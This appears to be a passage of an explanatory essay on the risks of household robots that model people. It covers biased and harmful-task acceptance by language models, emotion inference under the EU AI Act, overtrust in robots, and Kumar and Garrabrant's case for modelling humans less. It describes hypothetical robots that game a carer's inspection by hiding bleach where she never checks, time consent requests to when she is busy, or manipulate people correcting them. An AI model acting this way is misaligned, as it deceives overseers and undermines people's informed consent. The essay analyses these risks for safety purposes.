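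The models were also inconsistent. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same group. It also predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. GPT-3.5 gave white and nondisabled people a low priority for rescue, so the bias was not always against disadvantaged groups.

No robot acted on the models' answers, and the test forced the models to choose. A prompt that begins "I judge people as LOW, MEDIUM, or HIGH risk" leaves a model no room to object that nationality is irrelevant. A careful developer would not write such a prompt, but might build a system that automatically adds everything it knows about a person to every request.

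A second test gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of household and workplace tasks, some harmful, and asked which were acceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission. All four rejected "sexual predation", yet ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. These two apparently recognised the harm more easily when it was named than when it was described.

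Azeem told The Robot Report that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device (*Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers*, 2025). The models she tested are now several generations old. Cui and colleagues found that the leading newer models rarely agree to harmful goals, but their test scored how models handle hazards, so it does not show whether the newer models still treat people differently because of their religion or disability.

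Simple human models can also be unfair. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which software that detects people in images was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot cannot keep a protective distance from a child it has not detected. The remedy is probably to collect more data about the people the detector misses, which conflicts with the aim of collecting as little data as possible.

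### Reading feelings from faces

A robot that could tell when someone was frightened might slow down before the person jerked away. Many systems try to recognise emotions by assigning labels such as "fear" or "anger" to facial expressions. Azeem and colleagues note that scientists dispute this practice. Some theories treat emotions as fixed types, each with its own expression. Others hold that the brain constructs emotions in ways too complex for a simple list of types to capture. Observers can also respond differently to the same expression.

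Even a real link between scowling and anger may tell a robot little about the person in front of it. Suppose the adult in the kitchen is angry 5% of the time and scowls half the time when she is. She also scowls 10% of the time when she isn't angry, because she is concentrating or the pan is smoking. When she scowls, the probability that she is angry is:

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.21

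A robot that labelled every scowl as anger would be wrong about four times in five. It might then refuse to hand a scowling person a knife, or stay away when she needs help with a heavy pan. Missing an emotion that is there is more dangerous. If the robot classed a person's blank face as calm when she was frozen with fear, it might keep moving towards her.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception could cover a factory robot that slows down when it detects fear in a worker, but it does not let the same robot use the same camera to report which workers seem bored. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting people's life and health, not property. The Act's introductory text also treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so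 a robot may look for signs that a worker is about to fall asleep.

The ban does not cover a family in its own kitchen. It might apply if the adult at the stove were a paid carer, because the kitchen would then be her workplace.

The exception depends on the system's purpose, and a system built for safety can still misread people. A robot may not need to infer fear, because it could slow down whenever someone steps back or pulls their hands away, whether they are frightened, surprised or reaching for a towel.

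### Following a robot in a fire

People can also get hurt because they believe a robot understands more than it does. Robinette, Li and colleagues tested this by staging a fire (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). The experiment had 42 volunteers, most of them college students (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room. In some cases the robot went into the wrong room first and drove round in circles, and in others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in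 through.

According to the institute, all the volunteers followed the robot's directions, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

In the team's earlier simulations, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. A simpler possibility is that the volunteers trusted the organisers, since they were in somebody else's building and the organisers had labelled the robot as an emergency guide.

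Later results are mixed. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual experiment in which remote participants were either led to an exit by a single robot or directed from one robot to the next. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake earlier, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
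|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Here an earlier mistake did reduce trust, and other people's behaviour reduced it more. Wagner also reports that physical experiments meant to check the group's simulations gave mixed results. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical evacuation with 14 people, but it was run to model how they moved, not to repeat the test of trust. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that such experiments are hard to stage because the emergency has to be convincing. The 2016 result shows that people can follow a robot they have good reason to doubt, but it is not a reliable estimate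 of how many would.

### Attention that passes for competence

The guide robot showed no sign of understanding anyone. A robot that seems attentive may gain even more trust than it deserves. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search a large outdoor area for cubes together with a robot dog. The symbols on some of the cubes were the key to a code. The researchers varied two things:

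- **Competence.** The robot either found useful cubes or made frequent errors.
- **Attentiveness.** The robot either followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and hung its head when she didn't, or it kept its distance and ignored her.

Students who worked with an attentive but incompetent robot reported about as much trust in its abilities as those who worked with a competent one. When the robot was inattentive, poor performance reduced trust substantially.

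A hidden operator controlled the dog, so it only appeared attentive. The students saw it fail and still rated it as capable. In the kitchen, a robot that turned towards the adult and nodded as she spoke might make her think it was also watching the child. If she then left the room for a minute, the child could be in more danger than with a robot that looked like a vacuum cleaner.

However, Manor and colleagues measured what students reported, and nobody's safety depended on the dog. A parent who reports high trust in a robot on a questionnaire would not necessarily leave a toddler with it.

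People sometimes trust robots too little, as when most of Hellou and colleagues' participants rejected a true correction about the coloured balls. But *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found that when a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, participants tended to side with the robot and assume that the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot explained itself a lot or a little. The results may differ because Hellou's participants had just watched the balls go into the boxes, while people may expect a machine to keep better track of medicines than they do. If the robot's record is wrong, someone who trusts it could take a second dose.

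### Steering people

A robot that can predict how someone will respond to each of its actions can also choose the action that gets the response it is designed to seek. Suppose a manufacturer trains its robots to obtain permission to keep kitchen recordings. If a robot has learned that an adult in the home says yes 30% of the time when she is relaxed and 70% of the time when she is busy frying, it will ask while she is frying. She then agrees to something she would probably have refused if she had stopped to think, even though the robot has not lied and its model of her is accurate.

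There is little evidence of such influence from physical robots. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 people, who sat one at a time between two Furhat robots, mechanical heads with projected faces. Participants chose which of two words better described a set of pictures, heard the robots' answers and could then change their own. When both robots disagreed with them, participants switched in about a quarter of those trials.

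The researchers had chosen pictures that fitted both words about equally well, so people lost nothing by switching. One robot talked about how the pictures related to human life, to make it seem aware of human values. People looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for it. The experiment therefore shows that robots exerted some social pressure, but not that seeming to understand people increased it. Neither robot predicted anyone's reactions or adapted to them.

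Pusceddu and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which people conformed to groups of robots in some cases but not others. Younger participants tended to conform more, which is a reason for extra caution around the child.

The closest example of a machine influencing people by predicting their behaviour is Sadigh and colleagues' car, which calculated how to make a driver slow down or change lanes. It did this through its own movement, and the user study did not test persuasion. Experiments on chatbot persuasion use only conversation, so they cannot show whether a robot's physical presence adds to the effect.

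### The case for modelling people less

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue that some of these dangers would be much worse in very advanced AI. They want more research on systems that are useful without modelling humans.

Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI models people. People judge a result by whether it looks good. A result that looks good probably is good if the system knows little about people, but a system that has learned what people approve of may produce something that looks good without being good, much as a student who studies only old exam papers can pass without knowing the subject.

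Suppose a robot childproofs a kitchen and an adult inspects the result. Half of the robot's arrangements are safe, and 90% of the safe ones look safe to her. If the robot knows nothing about how she inspects a room, perhaps 20% of the dangerous ones also look safe to her. An arrangement that looks safe then has an 82% chance of being safe (0.45/(0.45 + 0.10)). If the robot has learned that she never checks behind the toaster, and hides the bleach there, 80% of the dangerous arrangements might look safe. The chance that a kitchen she approves is safe then falls to 53% (0.45/(0.45 + 0.40)).

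This could happen without intention to deceive, if training rewarded the robot for passing inspections. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a milder version of the problem remains even without a human model, because engineers who keep correcting a system until it passes their checks may also end up with one that fools them.

They also argue that human models make software errors more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system, it fails at puzzles, but the same mistake in a system that models what people want might make it pursue what they least want. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its behaviour or manipulate the people trying to correct it. More speculatively, a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

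Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider these arguments decisive and set out much of the opposing case. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. Even a task that seems independent of people, such as designing a transport system, contains information about the people who will use it. Another objection is that people need to supervise an advanced AI, and a system that learns from their supervision learns about them.

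The objection is even stronger for a robot that works among people. *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) tested this in a cooperative computer game. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but with a model of a human they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. The same pattern appeared less strongly in games with real people. The agents designed for a human partner did better because they adapted to how the human played. The study measured game scores, not injuries, but a robot that expects the adult to move like another robot could easily get in her way.

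The two sides disagree less about household robots than it may seem. Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about models of what people want, approve of and overlook. Predicting that the child will keep crawling in the same direction would do little to help a robot manipulate anyone. The danger they describe grows higher up the ladder, where a robot predicts beliefs and reactions. A robot could therefore model people's movement freely but their minds only where a specific hazard requires it.

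### Which precautions would help

Makers could limit what a robot models, process its data inside the robot, or delete records quickly. The table gives a judgement of what these precautions would achieve, based on how each harm comes about.

| Harm | Modelling less | Processing data in the robot | Deleting records quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and spying | Helps | Helps against outsiders, not against people in the home | Helps |
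| Unequal treatment | Helps if the planner never receives irrelevant characteristics | No effect | Little effect |
| Misread feelings | Helps if the robot responds to movement instead | No effect | No effect |
| Misplaced trust | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Steering | Helps | Little effect | Helps where it relies on a long history |

Processing data locally protects privacy but does not ensure fairness. Mistral 7B ran on the researchers' own computer and still assigned disgust to people of three religions. Misplaced trust needs a different remedy, because Manor's robot dog gained that trust without modelling people. Designers could avoid gestures that suggest the robot is paying attention when it isn't, and have it state plainly that it is not watching the child.

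A robot sometimes has to consider personal characteristics, since a blind adult needs spoken warnings and a toddler needs the kettle kept out of reach. But the language model that plans the robot's actions may need only the resulting instruction. For example, "Announce hot objects aloud" protects the blind adult without including her blindness in the model's input, so the model has less information that could lead it to discriminate against her.

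Deletion also has a drawback, because a robot that forgets where the adult last saw her pan cannot warn her that it has moved. But the robot needs that record only until she sees the pan in its new place, which may take a few minutes. Learning her habits takes weeks of observations, which are also the most revealing. In the kitchen, their main benefit is a better guess about whether she will turn to the stove or the fridge, and the robot could ask her that instead.
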